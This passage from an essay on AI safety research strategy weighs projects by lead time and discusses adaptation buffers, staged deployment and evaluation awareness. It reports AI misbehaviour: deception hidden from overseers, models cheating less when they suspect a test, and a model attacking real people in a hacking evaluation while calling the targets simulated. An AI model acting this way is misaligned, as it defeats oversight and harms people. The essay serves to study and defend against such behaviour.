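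AI could do much of the remaining work. But the essay warns against letting AI align itself unsupervised, so people would still have to plan the research and check the results. Checking may become the bottleneck, which is a reason to develop ways to check results before AI produces more safety research than anyone can read.

Person-years are also a poor measure if the problem needs an idea that only a few people are equipped to look for. Alignment would then be more like resolving P versus NP than like the Apollo program, and hiring thousands of engineers would help much less. Whether alignment is this kind of problem is a major point of disagreement between people who want a bigger field and people who want a pause.

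### Sorting projects by lead time

The lead times below are rough guesses, and individual projects will vary a lot.

| Work | Time before it helps | Value by a three-year deadline | Value by a ten-year deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product safeguards, such as limits on what an agent may do alone | Weeks to a year | High | Moderate, since new agents will need new safeguards |
| Evaluation methods, such as tests for deception | Six months to two years | High | High, if the methods keep up with the models |
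| Standards, such as how agents identify themselves to websites | Two to five years | Low, unless drafting has already begun | High |
| Training researchers | One year for an engineer changing fields, five or more for a new PhD | Mostly from career changers | High |
| Basic theory, such as how training gives a model its goals | Five years or more | Low | Uncertain, but possibly very high |

Training new researchers is the slow project most likely to justify the wait. Suppose an expert spends a year training one additional researcher, who then works on safety from year five through year ten. Those six years are worth 0.00021 on the earlier scale, compared with 0.000135 for a year of the expert's own research. Training is the better choice if the new researcher is at least about two-thirds as productive as the expert and wouldn't have joined the field anyway.

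There is a different reason to fund basic theory now. Its stages must be done in order, so a large team starting in 2032 may not be able to replace a small one starting today. AI already proves major theorems and could shorten the work, but someone has to decide which statements about safety are worth proving.

Standards are easy to neglect because they seem less urgent than research. They become harder to change once millions of agents and websites rely on incompatible systems, so it is easiest to agree on them while adoption is low.

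### Time to adapt

Banks, hospitals and governments can also prepare for a dangerous ability in the years before it becomes common. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it holds back good uses along with bad ones. They therefore recommend putting more effort into adapting to AI.

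In 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner developed this into a timetable in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Her "adaptation buffer" begins when people can clearly foresee that a frontier model will have a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available.

Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to make smallpox. Only a few companies can afford to build the strongest model, so governments can keep track of them. But a fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so keeping it from spreading requires ever more intrusive controls. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

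The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that even ordinary nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that inspectors can look for.

During a buffer, companies could use the best models to fix widely used software before attackers have similar ones, and governments could plan for recovery from large cyberattacks. To prepare for engineered diseases, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and fund vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner offers these as illustrations, since she isn't an expert in either field.

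The buffers may be short. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to ten months. If forecasters can see a capability coming six months before a frontier model has it, the buffer lasts 10 to 16 months. That may be enough time to stockpile masks, but it is too little time to develop a universal flu vaccine. Work on the slowest defenses therefore has to begin before anyone can say exactly when the threat will arrive. Better forecasts would lengthen the buffer, and so would modest delays in releasing open-weight models, which Toner supports.

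Slow adoption also gives people time to prepare for attacks on assistants. In the earlier example of a self-spreading message, the danger begins when 10% of people have an agent. If 5% have one now, and agents spread at the same rate as AI among American firms, the share will reach 10% in about a year and a half. If only 1% have one now, it will take about five years.

Toner acknowledges two important limits to her approach. Several threats could arrive within a few years, too fast for institutions to handle. She also doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against an AI system that escapes human control. A system could escape control while still inside the company that built it, before anyone else has access to its abilities, so there may be no buffer.

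### Learning from gradual deployment

Widespread use exposes an agent's rare faults, and a gradual release limits the damage they do before the developer can fix them. If an agent makes a serious error once in a million tasks, 10,000 people who each give it ten tasks a day will encounter about three such errors in a month. With 100 million people, there would be about 1,000 on the first day.

Anthropic's experience with the Mythos Preview model supports this approach. The company added a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model more widely as an agent. The most concerning behavior appeared only later, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A day is too short to test how a model behaves on long tasks with network access. The institute recommends relying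 less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

Outsiders can learn from deployment only if developers share what they find. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public risk report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### When a clean record is false comfort

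Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI strategy, objects that success with weak systems may mislead researchers. In his hypothetical story, companies notice that their AI systems sometimes deceive people. They penalize the deception in training, and the number of known incidents falls. But the number would also fall if the systems had learned to avoid getting caught. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping program.

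Suppose an evaluator thinks a fix has a 90% chance of making a model honest and a 10% chance of making it good at hiding its dishonesty. If neither outcome would lead to incidents, the evaluator should still put the chance of honesty at 90% after one year without incidents, or after ten.

Karnofsky also worries that a system that behaves well while people control it may behave differently once it has the power to resist them. His other worry is that weak systems may lack the abilities that would make stronger ones dangerous, so researchers can't study those abilities in advance. If he is right, researchers would learn little about the first superhuman AI from ten years of safe experience with personal assistants.

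The objection applies only to faults that an agent conceals. An agent that deletes a database or pays the wrong person isn't hiding anything, and its developer can learn from each case. Gradual deployment therefore seems a good way to find ordinary errors, but not to rule out deliberate concealment.

### Models that suspect a test

Karnofsky's worry is more pressing now that models often suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure doesn't show how certain the model was, or whether it behaved better as a result. If a model suspected a test just as often in ordinary use, the suspicion would not make it harder to evaluate.

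The problem arises when a model is more likely to suspect it is being tested during tests than outside them, and that suspicion changes what it does. cheema uses "evaluation invariance" to mean how consistently a model behaves whether or not it believes it is in a test.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured this directly. The experiment used a task that tempts models to cheat, and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

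If those rates held more widely, tests would be badly misleading. A model that cheats 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time otherwise would cheat in 8% of cases in an evaluation where it was suspicious 96% of the time. If it were suspicious only 10% of the time in real use, it would cheat in 31% of cases there.

More realistic tests might help. In one set of coding tasks, GPT-5 and three Claude models did little better than chance at telling tests from real use. But those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

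Models also make the opposite mistake, taking real targets for part of a test. During the British hacking evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through the software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

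Apollo Research (2026) recommends giving outside evaluators white-box access, which lets them examine and alter a model's internal workings. Evaluators could then look for suspicion that the model never states and see how its behavior changes when they suppress it. Without this access, governments may soon struggle to verify a developer's claims about loss of control.

### What to do under either deadline

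Some work is worth doing whether the field has three years or ten:

- Evaluators should develop tests that remain informative when a model suspects a test, and developers should give outsiders enough access to run them.
- Developers should monitor and contain their internal models, because the most dangerous system may never have a customer.
- They should release agents in stages, publish serious incidents and be able to correct a fault quickly on every agent they run.
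- Governments should start on defenses that take years to build, such as disease monitoring, without waiting for a precise forecast.

If the three-year deadline were certain, nearly all researchers should work on evaluation, monitoring and containment, and new PhD programs would be a waste of time. With a certain ten-year deadline, it would make sense to put perhaps half of today's effort into training, standards and basic theory. Given a 30% chance of the earlier date, a reasonable compromise is to give about two-thirds of today's effort to work that could help within three years and the rest to slower projects. The models above are too crude to determine the exact split, so it is a matter of judgment.

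The field should revisit this split every year. A five-year PhD program that starts in 2029 would produce researchers two years before a 2036 deadline, but one that starts in 2032 would produce them a year after it.
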